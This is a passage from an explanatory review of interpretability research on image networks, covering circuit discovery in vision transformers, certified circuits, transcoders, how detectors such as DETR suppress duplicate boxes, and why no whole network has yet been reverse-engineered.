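On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with roughly 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. Żukowska and her coauthors compared them with random pruning and with two versions of edge attribution patching, which was also developed for language models. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) describes attribution patching as a faster alternative to the one-by-one search that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement without carrying it out. The basic version did little better than random pruning on ViT-B. The other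 version, which averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs, did better, but its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy.

That factor of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because a circuit ten times as large as one with 9% of the edges would contain 90% of the network's edges, so the competing method would hardly have simplified anything. Vi-CD also does much more computation, because it tries every replacement at least once. The comparison is good evidence that gradients are a poor shortcut in these models and that a small set of edges can carry the information about an object.

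The accuracy test is also limited because it uses only photographs of the circuit's own class. It can't show whether the zebra circuit would classify a horse as a zebra. Żukowska's team partly addressed this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training.

### Shared routes and misleading labels

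Żukowska and her coauthors compare two circuits by calculating the IoU of their edges, which they call Jaccard similarity. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with those for revolvers or fish. The revolver circuit overlapped most with those for rifles. The model therefore seems to send information about similar objects through similar sets of edges, although it could still use the information from a shared edge differently for each class.

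A stronger check on a circuit is whether changing it has the effect we would expect from its name. Text easily misleads CLIP models, which may label an apple as an iPod if it has a note saying "iPod" taped to it. Vi-CD can find the edges that carry such text if the two photographs swap roles, so that the one with writing is the original and the plain one is the copy. The team then worked out how the text typically changed the output of each node in this circuit and subtracted that change while the model ran.

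The researchers increased the subtraction until the attacks succeeded 90% less often, so the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative than the 90% figure. For attacks using large text, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For attacks using text around the border, it fell to 49.9%. Applying the same subtraction to an equal number of edges outside the circuit didn't stop the attacks until the model's accuracy had begun to collapse.

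In a related test, adding words for weapons to captions misled the model in 11.7% of cases. Steering through the circuits for weapons lowered this to about 5%, but steering through random sets of edges of the same size lowered it to about 9%. Part of the effect therefore comes from simply disturbing the model.

Rajaram's team had achieved something similar in an earlier CLIP model by removing its text circuit, which raised accuracy from 3% to 87% on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them. These experiments support the claim that the circuits carry information about text, but removing a circuit works equally well whether or not anyone knows how the model reads.

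### Circuits that change with the photographs

A search that starts from example images may pick up incidental features of those images. If many photographs of digital watches show a wrist, neurons for wrists will score highly, and a different set of photographs could give a different circuit. Żukowska's team ran Vi-CD 20 times per class with different samples of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges each would share about 165 edges. Using more photographs made the circuits more alike.

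*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee against such changes. Its method is a form of randomised smoothing that works with any search algorithm. It runs the search many times on randomly altered data and takes a vote across the runs. In the main tests on images, each run drops every photograph with a probability of 60% and searches for a circuit with the rest. After 1,000 runs, the final circuit contains only the neurons that more than 95% of the runs included. The method rejects neurons that more than 95% of the runs excluded and makes no decision about the others, which it also leaves out.

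The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose someone adds one photograph to the collection. In 60% of the runs, the method drops the new photograph and finds the same circuit as before, so the addition can change at most 40% of the votes. A neuron with more than 95% of the votes must keep more than 55%, which is still a majority. Two new photographs are both absent in only 36% of the runs, so the neuron's share could fall to 31%. For a dropping probability $p$ and a voting threshold $\tau$, the majority is safe after $r$ changes if

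$$\tau - (1 - p^{\,r}) \ge 0.5, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, so $r$ is 1. The main results on images are therefore guaranteed against a change to one photograph, with 99.9% confidence. A guarantee against five changes would require dropping about 89% of the photographs in every run, leaving few to search with unless the collection is large. Anani and her coauthors report guarantees for up to 59 changes with larger collections.

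In practice, the circuits were more stable than the guarantee requires. When the team repeated the search on photographs from other datasets, the certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones. They were also smaller and more accurate. The table shows the results for ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with each type of circuit at its best size. The team found all the circuits in the table using ImageNet photographs.

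| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% and 34% |
| ImageNet-C, with added noise and blur | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% and 42% |
| OOD-CV, with unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% and 27% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because networks fail on them | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% and 34% |

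In the last row, ResNet-101 gets 7% of the photographs right, while the circuit that is supposed to explain it gets 94% right. Faithfulness is defined as the network's accuracy minus the circuit's, which is −87 points here, so the circuit easily passes. But it can't explain why the network fails on the other 93% of the photographs.

Each circuit in this test has to recognise only its own class, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would be 100% accurate on crocodiles. Removing neurons can also raise accuracy. Suppose that on a photograph of a crocodile in a swamp, "crocodile" scores 3 and "log" scores 4. Removing the neurons for bark lowers "log" to 1, so the network answers "crocodile". The same removal would make the network more likely to call a real log a crocodile, but this accuracy measure includes no photographs of logs.

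Anani and her coauthors observe that larger circuits lose accuracy because they bring in competing features, and they interpret the removed neurons as spurious. For digital watches, the neurons they kept respond to watch faces and dials, while those without a clear vote mostly respond to hands, wrists and other things that tend to appear with a watch. If ResNet-101 does use wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them may be more accurate, but it leaves out part of how the network works. Certification is useful because it shows that a circuit doesn't depend on one particular photograph, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses the same method.

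### Circuits made of features

The nodes in Vi-CD's graph are large. One MLP block in ViT-B has about 4.7 million weights, more than two thirds as many as all of InceptionV1. A circuit that passes through several such blocks leaves most of the computation hidden inside its nodes.

Transcoders are an attempt to open these blocks. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a network, a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP block does. It takes the block's input $x$, computes the strengths $f_k(x)$ of a few features from a large dictionary and adds up the directions $d_k$ to predict the block's output:

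$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k$$

The advantage for circuits is that connections between features no longer have to depend on the image. Suppose a "stripes" feature in one layer adds the vector (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream, and a "zebra" feature in a later layer reads the stream with the weights (1, 0.5). Their connection has strength 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 for every image. A person can read this number much as Olah's team read the weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron. This holds only for information that stays at the same patch, because what attention moves between patches depends on the image.

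*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites this kind of consistency across inputs as a reason to prefer transcoders to sparse autoencoders. The study first finds a sparse circuit of transcoder features that reproduces a vision transformer's prediction, then links each feature to concrete concepts. Its transcoders keep 1,024 features active, more than the 768 numbers in each vector of ViT-B, so a reader of such a circuit still has many features to go through.

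The imitation is also imperfect. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the error, the part of each block's output that the transcoder misses, as a separate node in the diagram. Suppose a block contributes 5 to the score for "zebra" and its transcoder features account for 4. The error node then contributes 1, and nobody knows what it computes. If the error node contributed 4 instead, the named features would account for only a fifth of the block's contribution.

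Some researchers use cross-layer transcoders, which predict each block's output from the features of all the layers up to that point (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether transcoder features are much of an improvement on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If this is also true of vision models, a transcoder may mostly relabel neurons that people could have studied directly.

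### A wiring diagram is not yet an algorithm

Conmy and his coauthors claim to have automated only one step, identifying the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) divides reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Vi-CD decomposes a network and checks that the pieces it kept are enough. Somebody still has to propose what each piece does, and this description step is the one that would produce an algorithm.

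A faithful circuit can be compatible with several algorithms. Suppose the circuit for "zebra" has an edge that carries stripes and one that carries legs, and both lead to the same MLP block. The block might require stripes and legs together, or it might add them up as separate pieces of evidence:

| Stripes | Legs | Block that needs both | Block that adds them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
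| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, cutting either edge lowers the output by at least 0.5, so a search with a threshold of 0.1 keeps both edges and returns the same diagram. But the block that needs both inputs combines parts into an object, while the other collects evidence as a BagNet does. Even a perfect list of edges would therefore not settle the dispute over parts and texture. Settling it for this block would require recording its output when only one of the two inputs is present.

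The diagrams also leave out where in the image things happen. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods for language models treat a circuit as the same at every position in the text. Vi-CD likewise has one switch per edge for all the patches. It can find that an attention head in layer 4 sends important information to a block in layer 7, but not that the attention head first moved that information from the animal's head to its body.

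A few results do state a procedure, and the clearest come from Hamblin and his coauthors. One neuron in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet depends on 12,864 kernels. They cut these down to 13, and the pruned neuron's activations still correlated highly with the original ones. With only 13 kernels, the whole path from the pixels to the neuron fits on a single page. The strongest connections appear to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre of the neuron's window. The feature visualization of the original neuron had suggested something far more complicated.

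They also analyzed a neuron in the next layer that responds to concentric circles. They drew arcs of different sizes and orientations, and searched for the kernels responsible for the response to one arc. The resulting circuit responded to arcs of every size at that orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. Circuits for two different orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels. Corners lowered the neuron's activation, again through separate kernels for different angles. In effect, the neuron adds up the evidence for arcs at each orientation and subtracts the evidence for corners.

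For a neuron that responds to terriers and metal cylinders, the same method found two circuits that shared their first-layer kernels and then diverged. When the team instead split the photographs at random, each half gave nearly the same circuit. This supports PURE's assumption that a neuron's unrelated meanings can have separate causes.

In all these cases, the software made the network small enough for people to interpret. Their interpretations still need the kind of test that Olah and Christiano proposed for curves. "Magenta dot to the right of the centre" is specific enough to write as a few lines of code, so researchers could replace the AlexNet neuron with that code and measure the network's accuracy. Drawing magenta dots on plain backgrounds and checking whether the original neuron fires would be just as useful. The neuron might also require a second condition that nearly all of the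 2,000 random photographs meet, and a high correlation on those photographs could fail to reveal it.

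## What is known about networks that also locate objects?

The circuits that researchers have traced so far end in a label or in the activation of a single neuron, so they don't explain how an object detector places its boxes or avoids reporting the same dog twice. In most detectors, though, programmers wrote some steps of that procedure by hand, so people can read those steps directly.

### Written steps and learned steps

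Most detectors begin with a backbone, often a classifier without its final layer, which turns the image into a grid of features. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, then places a fixed set of boxes, called anchors, in several sizes and shapes at every position in the grid. In the first stage, a small network scores each anchor for whether it contains an object of any kind and outputs four numbers that correct the anchor's position and size. In the second stage, another small network uses the features inside the best-scoring boxes to output a label and four more corrections for each box. YOLO, a one-stage detector, skips the first stage and predicts labels and boxes for the whole grid at once.

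The corrections go through a written formula. If an anchor has its centre at $x_a$ and a width of $w_a$, the outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$ give a box with

$$x = x_a + w_a t_x, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w}$$

If a network outputs 0.1 and 0.2 for an anchor centred at 200 pixels and 100 pixels wide, the resulting box is centred at 210 pixels and is about 122 pixels wide. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but how the network computes 0.1 and 0.2 is unexplained.

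Neighbouring anchors overlap the same dog, so both designs produce many boxes for it. Programmers deal with this by a written rule called non-maximum suppression (NMS):

1. Keep the box with the highest score.
2. Delete every other box with the same label whose IoU with it is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

Take three "dog" boxes, each 10 by 10 units, side by side and shifted by three units each time:

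| Box | Left and right edge | Score | IoU with A | IoU with B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 10 | 0.9 | – | 0.54 | Keep |
| B | 3 and 13 | 0.8 | 0.54 | – | Delete |
| C | 6 and 16 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | Keep |

The rule keeps A and deletes B. C overlaps B as much as A does, but B has already been deleted, so the rule keeps C and the detector reports two dogs. If A and B swapped scores, the rule would keep B and delete A and C, and the detector would report one dog. If B contained a second dog standing close behind the first, the rule would still delete B, because it uses only the scores and boxes, not the image.

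NMS is therefore a fully human-understandable algorithm. It can be written in three lines, and a person can predict all its outputs, including its mistakes.

### DETR replaces the written rule with training

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector without anchors or NMS. A transformer encoder lets all positions of the backbone's grid exchange information. A decoder starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries, each of which becomes one prediction. In each of the decoder's six layers, the queries exchange information with one another through self-attention and collect information from the image through cross-attention. Finally, a small network turns each query into a label, or "no object", and four numbers for the centre, height and width of a box.

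| Step | Faster R-CNN | YOLO (classic versions) | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Candidate locations | Written anchors, learned selection | Written grid or anchors | Learned queries |
| Labels | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Boxes | Learned corrections, written formula | Learned corrections, written formula | Learned coordinates |
| Removal of duplicates | Written (NMS) | Written (NMS) | Learned |

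DETR learns to avoid duplicates because of how its training scores predictions. For each training image, a written procedure pairs every real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs that fit best overall. All other predictions should be "no object". Suppose two queries both predict the same dog with 90% confidence and give "no object" the other 10%. Only one is paired with the dog. The other incurs a penalty of $-0.1 \ln 0.1$, or 0.23, where the first 0.1 is a weight that Carion's team gives to unmatched predictions. If it had predicted the dog with only 1% confidence, its penalty would be 0.001.

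The pairing needs the correct answers, so it runs only during training. Afterwards the network relies on its weights alone. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP), which runs up to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or produces false, duplicate or loose boxes. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled boxes, DETR and a Faster R-CNN of about the same size both reached 42.0. DETR is simpler to program but harder to explain, because it replaces a readable rule with weights that people can't read.

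### What the attention maps show

Most accounts of how DETR works start from maps of its attention weights, which are easy to draw on an image. Carion and colleagues picked a few points in a photograph and mapped which other positions the encoder's last layer attended to from those points. The maps seemed to separate neighbouring objects. In the decoder, attention fell mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. They hypothesised that the encoder separates the objects and the decoder then needs only their extremities to find the label and the edges of the box.

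A DETR trained without encoder layers had an AP 3.9 points lower overall and 6.0 points lower on large objects. This fits the hypothesis, but removing the encoder also made the network shallower and removed 7.9 million parameters, which could lower its AP whatever the encoder does.

Attention maps from later variants of DETR show a clearer pattern. In *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence* (2021), five of the eight attention heads cover the four extremities of an object and a region inside it. According to *Conditional DETR V2* (2022), the highlighted regions near the edges grow with the object. *Decoupled DETR* (2023) uses separate branches to predict boxes and labels, and its maps show that the box branch attends more to edges, while the label branch attends more to the most distinctive region. These maps suggest an algorithm that finds an object's four outermost points and draws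 a box through them.

These drawings don't test that algorithm, because they show only where a head collects information, not what it collects or how later layers use it. A head that attends to a cat's ears could be passing on the height of the top edge, evidence for "cat", or both. The designers also changed how the network handles position, so the clear division between heads may not apply to the original DETR.

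Some measurements suggest that these networks get information about position from more than one source. DETR receives explicit position codes for each grid cell. When Carion's team trained it without any of these codes, it still reached 32.8 AP, compared with 40.6 for the full model, so the backbone must supply some information about position. In *DS-Det*, Cao, Lan and colleagues (2025) removed the positional part of the object queries from DINO, a DETR variant unrelated to DINOv2, and AP changed by at most 0.3 points. An explanation that relied on these parts because they are called positional would be mostly wrong.

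In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reconstruct images from DETR's activations at several stages, to see which information survives. When they coloured a stop sign green, it was still green in reconstructions from the backbone but red in reconstructions from the decoder. The red could come from the reconstructing network, which has to fill in any colour that DETR discards. The team also tested recoloured photographs, which didn't affect DETR's detection performance but lowered a vision transformer's classification accuracy. DETR therefore seems to discard much of an object's colour before producing its answer, which narrows down what information its algorithm could use.

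### How the decoder suppresses duplicates

Duplicate removal is the best-studied part of DETR. Carion and colleagues applied NMS to the predictions after each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information about the image. The benefit shrank with depth, and after the last layers NMS slightly lowered AP because it deleted correct boxes. So the decoder must handle at least some overlapping objects better than NMS does.

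Cao and colleagues removed self-attention from DINO's decoder. AP fell from 49.0 to 44.1, but average recall, which measures how many real objects the detector finds, fell only from 72.7 to 72.1. The detector still found nearly as many objects but reported more false boxes. In a related design without self-attention, adding NMS, a written rule, raised AP from 46.8 to 47.5, while adding self-attention raised it to 49.1. Cao and colleagues call the two gains comparable, but the gain from NMS was less than a third of the gain from self-attention. NMS also lowered recall by 2.6 points, whereas self-attention raised it by 1.2.

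The suppressed predictions mostly don't move away from the object. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that DETR variants typically give one prediction per object a meaningful confidence and push the others close to zero, even though many of those others still have accurate boxes. They derive this from the training loss. Let $P$ be the probability that training will pair a given query with the object. The confidence that minimises the query's expected penalty is

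$$p = \frac{P}{P + 0.1\,(1-P)}$$

If two queries each have an even chance of being assigned the dog, both should report it with 91% confidence, which would produce a duplicate. The ideal confidence falls to 9% only when $P$ is down to 1%. To suppress duplicates well, the decoder must therefore make it almost certain which query is assigned the object. In Marr's terms, this explains what the decoder should compute and why, but not the steps by which the weights single out one query.

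Any such procedure needs a way to break ties. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDS-DETR* that self-attention treats the queries as an unordered set, so two identical queries must produce identical predictions, whatever the weights are. DETR's learned queries differ from the start, which could break ties, but nobody has stated the resulting tie-breaking rule.

Lee's team built a step into their own detector that chooses among duplicate boxes. The first five decoder layers produce several good boxes per object. The sixth sorts the queries by confidence and lets each one attend only to queries with higher confidence and to ten extra learned vectors. If a higher-confidence query is a duplicate, the lower-confidence one receives an update that cancels its label. Otherwise, the query attends to one of the extra vectors, which leaves it nearly unchanged.

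| AP measured after | Without NMS | With NMS |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 11.4 | 49.7 |
| Layer 6, the suppressor | 49.8 | 49.6 |

Replacing the sixth layer with NMS gives 49.7, practically the same as the learned layer's 49.8. This comparison is a version of Christiano's replacement test, although Lee's team didn't present it that way. By that standard, people have an algorithm for this one layer, and it replaces the layer far more completely than the handwritten curve circuit replaced the natural one.

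However, equal scores don't show that the layer works like NMS. NMS scores slightly higher when loose boxes count as correct (67.5 against 67.1 at an IoU of 0.5), and the learned layer scores higher when boxes must fit tightly (54.2 against 53.5 at 0.75). The layer doesn't adjust the boxes, so both methods choose from the same set and evidently rank or select boxes differently.

The order of the steps also differs. In the example with three boxes, NMS deletes B before it considers C, whereas Lee's layer makes all comparisons at once, so C can still attend to B. A parallel rule that deleted every box overlapping a more confident one by more than half would delete C, which NMS keeps. Lee and colleagues found that the layer's attention tends to increase with overlap, but AP barely fell when they removed all explicit information about position, so the layer presumably recognises duplicates largely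 from the contents of the queries. A person can read which query is able to suppress which, because Lee's team wrote that part, but the condition for suppression is still in the weights.

### Heat maps for boxes

Other researchers treat the detector as a black box and ask which pixels matter. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered random parts of an image many times and recorded a classifier's score each time. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted this method to detectors under the name D-RISE. It takes one detection, runs the detector on thousands of partly covered copies and looks for the most similar detection in each. In simplified form, the similarity is

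$$s = \text{IoU}(b, b') \times \text{sim}(p, p')$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the two boxes and $p$ and $p'$ their lists of label scores. The heat map is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by its similarity, so pixels that help to preserve the detection come out bright.

D-RISE makes a separate map for each detection, so it can distinguish between objects in the same image. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a scan in which a detector marked two nodules although there was only one. D-RISE produced separate maps for the correct and incorrect boxes, while the other methods mixed the two.

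The map still combines effects on the box and the label in one number. Suppose that covering a dog's legs removes the bottom fifth of the box but doesn't change the label, so $s$ is 0.8. Covering its collar might leave the box unchanged but reduce the label similarity to 0.8, so $s$ would again be 0.8. The map would then show the legs and the collar as equally important, without showing which affected the box and which affected the label.

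Separate maps for boxes and labels would fix that but would still not show what procedure the detector follows. If the tip of the dog's tail is bright in the map for the box, the detector might place the box's edge at the outermost point it finds, or it might recognise the dog's pose from its head and tail and infer a typical length. Lengthening the tail by 20 pixels in an image editor would help to distinguish these explanations. The edge should move by 20 pixels under the first and by less under the second.

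Maps made from DETR's own attention are also fairly coarse. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) scores them as outlines of the objects in 5,000 COCO photographs, and lowers the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.2 because the outlines are often discontinuous.

### What a circuit study would have to recover

Nobody seems to have published a study that reverse engineers how a detector produces its boxes to the standard of the curve circuit, or one that applies sparse autoencoders or circuit discovery to YOLO or DETR for that purpose. Rathjens and colleagues note that recent work on DETR has mostly changed the architecture to make it more interpretable instead of analysing existing models. *SegCompass* (2026) takes the same approach to segmentation, the task of outlining objects pixel by pixel. It builds a sparse autoencoder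 into the model, so the features are part of the design rather than found in an existing network.

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) comes closer, because it sets weights to zero in already-trained detectors. It notes that most ablation studies aim to justify a new component rather than to learn about a model's internal structure. Zeroing weights can show that a component matters for predicting boxes, but not what it computes.

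A full explanation would have to include how the network computes coordinates. The attention maps suggest a hypothesis that is specific enough to test. Suppose one head finds the left extremity of a dog at position $l$, another finds the right one at $r$, and later steps compute

$$\text{centre} = \frac{l + r}{2}, \qquad \text{width} = r - l$$

If positions are measured as fractions of the image's width, a nose at 0.2 and a tail at 0.6 give a box with a centre of 0.4 and a width of 0.4. A researcher could edit a copy of the image so that the nose reaches to 0.1, then use activation patching to replace the left head's output for the original image with its output for the copy. If the hypothesis is right, the centre moves to 0.35 and the width grows to 0.5. If the whole box moves left and keeps its width, the head carries a position for the entire object, and the size comes from somewhere else.

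Vi-CD's method could be used to find the relevant components, with a different pair of images. Moving the zebra 30 pixels to the side, instead of painting it out, should isolate the connections that carry its position. The score would have to measure the change in the box, since the label should stay the same. DETR may be a convenient model to start with because there could be few active neurons to examine. *Utilizing dynamic sparsity on pretrained DETR* (2025), a study of efficiency, reports that up to 97% of the activations in the first layer of its MLP blocks are zero. Each of these layers has 2,048 neurons, so at 97% only about 60 would be active at a time.

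The explanation would also have to cover how the network separates an object from its neighbour. Two overlapping dogs of the same breed are a good test, because label and texture don't distinguish them. Doshi's team blocked attention between chosen patches in DINOv2, and the same could be done in DETR's encoder, either between the two dogs' patches or within each dog's. If the boxes then merged, the encoder's attention would be what separates the dogs, as Carion's team suspects. Blocking self-attention between the two queries in the decoder would test whether DETR keeps the second dog's box because of that exchange or in spite of it. A proposed rule should then predict which boxes DETR keeps on new photographs, especially where two dogs overlap so much that NMS would delete one of their boxes.

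## What has kept any whole network from being explained?

Researchers have reverse-engineered more of InceptionV1 than of any other image network, but they are still far from finished. In a 2021 text published by Bergal and Beckstead, Olah estimated that the network was "about 30% reverse engineered as measured by neuron count" and called this by far the closest anyone had come to explaining a whole network. In their 2025 review of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that most research still addresses only fragments of the task.

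Olah doesn't say what test a neuron had to pass to count towards the 30%. Zimmermann estimates that the network has roughly 7,000 neurons, so 30% would be about 2,100. Very few of these can have been studied as closely as the curve neurons. The curve circuit, the largest anyone had carefully understood, has about 50,000 parameters, or 0.7% of the network's 6.8 million. The network's final set of weights alone is twenty times larger. Most of the 2,100 probably had a plausible description, backed by example images and a look at the largest weights.

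The share of neurons that are understood also overstates how much of the algorithm is known, because the algorithm depends on the connections between neurons too. If the understood 30% were scattered evenly across the network, both ends of a connection would be understood in only 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If they were all in the early layers, Olah's layer-by-layer argument would hold only up to some depth.

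### Labour and size

Olah's team expected to spend a week studying the ten curve neurons, but it took them months. If one person needed three months for each family of ten, all 7,000 neurons would take 175 years of work. The team says, however, that the basics of a neuron family are usually visible at a glance from feature visualizations and example photographs. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons the first time they saw them.

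That first impression was correct, but they know this only because of the months of work that followed. In Zimmermann's 2023 study, people who could predict which photographs would produce a neuron's most extreme responses did much worse with photographs that produced less extreme ones.

Even 175 years of work is not prohibitive, since a thousand people could do it in about nine weeks. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that having 1,000 people audit networks didn't seem entirely crazy if the stakes were high, and compared it to the number who work on internet security. The field has never had anything like 1,000 people. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a database of academic papers for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found 23 publications from 2024, compared with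 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They add that much of the work appears on blogs and forums, which the database doesn't list.

For larger networks, the numbers are less encouraging:

| | Parameters | Compared with the curve circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Curve circuit | 50,000 | 1 |
| InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | 136 times |
| ConvNeXt-B, the largest network in Zimmermann's 2023 study | 89 million | 1,780 times |
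| Largest language models in 2021 | Hundreds of billions | Millions of times |

Many current vision models are larger than ConvNeXt-B.

Olah hopes to close part of the gap by using recurring patterns such as symmetry. Rotated families become rarer after the early layers, so the saving across all of InceptionV1 must be much smaller than the 50-fold saving in the curve circuit. A 50-fold saving across the whole network would leave about 136,000 independent numbers, less than three times the curve circuit's full count.

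He also expects features to become crisper as models improve, because stronger models can separate things that weaker ones have to mix together. He cites an experiment by Jacob Hilton in which features became easier to interpret as the training data became more varied. In Zimmermann's results for vision models, however, the more accurate models tended to have less interpretable single neurons. Perhaps the crisper features exist but don't correspond to single neurons.

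Olah also suggests studying a network's larger structures first, so that researchers can ignore the ones irrelevant to their question, as a doctor treating a heart patient can ignore the foot. This would help an auditor with a specific worry, but a complete explanation of the network has to cover every structure.

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano argues that scale is the wrong thing to worry about for now, because people almost never understand even a small piece of a network well, so there is little to scale up. Once they do, he sees a very good chance of automating the exact steps they took, efficiently enough for the largest models. He says he would change his mind if people understood many small circuits without the work getting easier or teaching them anything general.

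Nobody can check that condition yet, because there are too few finished examples, and even the handwritten curve circuit was only a partial success. Christiano gives a good reason for researchers to finish small pieces first. His prediction about automation is weaker, because it depends on people finding steps that work on the hard neurons as well as on the curves.

### Small errors that add up

People who interpret a neuron read its large weights and skip the rest. A neuron in InceptionV1's second convolutional stage, for example, has 576 weights. Suppose that 20 of them are 0.3, the other 556 have a magnitude of 0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 6. If the small ones have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.5 in either direction. If they all have the same sign, they contribute about 11, nearly twice as much as the large weights. Whether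 weights can safely be skipped therefore depends on how they combine on real images, which can't be judged from the size of each one.

Errors can also build up from one layer to the next. Let $e$ be the error that the account of one layer introduces, as a share of the size of that layer's activations. Let $g$ be the factor by which a layer shrinks or magnifies the error it receives. If all the errors push in the same direction, the error after layer $n$ is

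$$E_n = g\,E_{n-1} + e, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

For the 22 layers of InceptionV1, with the same $e$ and $g$ in every layer, this gives:

| Error introduced by each layer | Layers shrink errors ($g = 0.8$) | Layers pass errors on ($g = 1$) | Layers magnify errors ($g = 1.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| 5% | 25% | 110% | 357% |

An error of 100% is as large as the activations themselves, so the description would be useless by then. The assumption that all errors add in the same direction is pessimistic. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, and 5% per layer with $g = 1$ would grow to about 23% instead of 110%.

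Some errors should shrink as they pass through the layers, because ReLU erases any error that only makes a negative value more negative, and max pooling discards errors in all but the largest activation. But barely visible changes to a drawing moved the curve neurons by several standard deviations, so layers can also magnify small differences.

Results from language models suggest that the errors are related. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of what sparse autoencoders leave out when they rebuild a model's activations. A linear formula could predict much of the error's direction and size from the original activations, so the autoencoders were missing something systematic. In another study, researchers put an autoencoder's rebuilt activations back into GPT-2 Small. Performance fell by 10% when they had trained the autoencoder on text for the specific task, and by 40% when they had used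 the full range of text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds a more basic difficulty. Any translation from millions of activations into a few human concepts loses information, and nobody can easily estimate how much, because the lost part is what people don't understand. Christiano's replacement test partly avoids this problem by measuring the effect of the loss without requiring anyone to describe it. Applying the test to a whole network would mean replacing the first layer with readable code, then the first two, and so on, and recording the accuracy each time. If accuracy levelled off after a few layers, later layers would be absorbing the errors. If it kept falling, even good accounts of single layers wouldn't combine into an account of the network.

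### Several algorithms can fit one network

Olah's question makes sense only if a network has an algorithm to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation would pass the field's own tests if researchers could check every candidate. They used networks small enough to make this possible. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, had learned exclusive or, the rule that the simplified dog-head detector followed.

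More than one procedure can compute this rule. One checks for a snout to the left of the eyes but not the right, and for a snout to the right but not the left, and fires if either is true. Another checks for at least one snout and for both snouts, and fires if the first is true and the second is false.

| $L$ | $R$ | Left but not right | Right but not left | At least one | Both | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
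| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two procedures always give the same answer but take different steps, so looking at the neurons in the middle of a network should show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit in the network alone, with everything else removed, and 85 computed the rule perfectly. For each of those 85, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 536 on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons affected the output just as changing the step would affect the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different matches between them.

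The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one reading.

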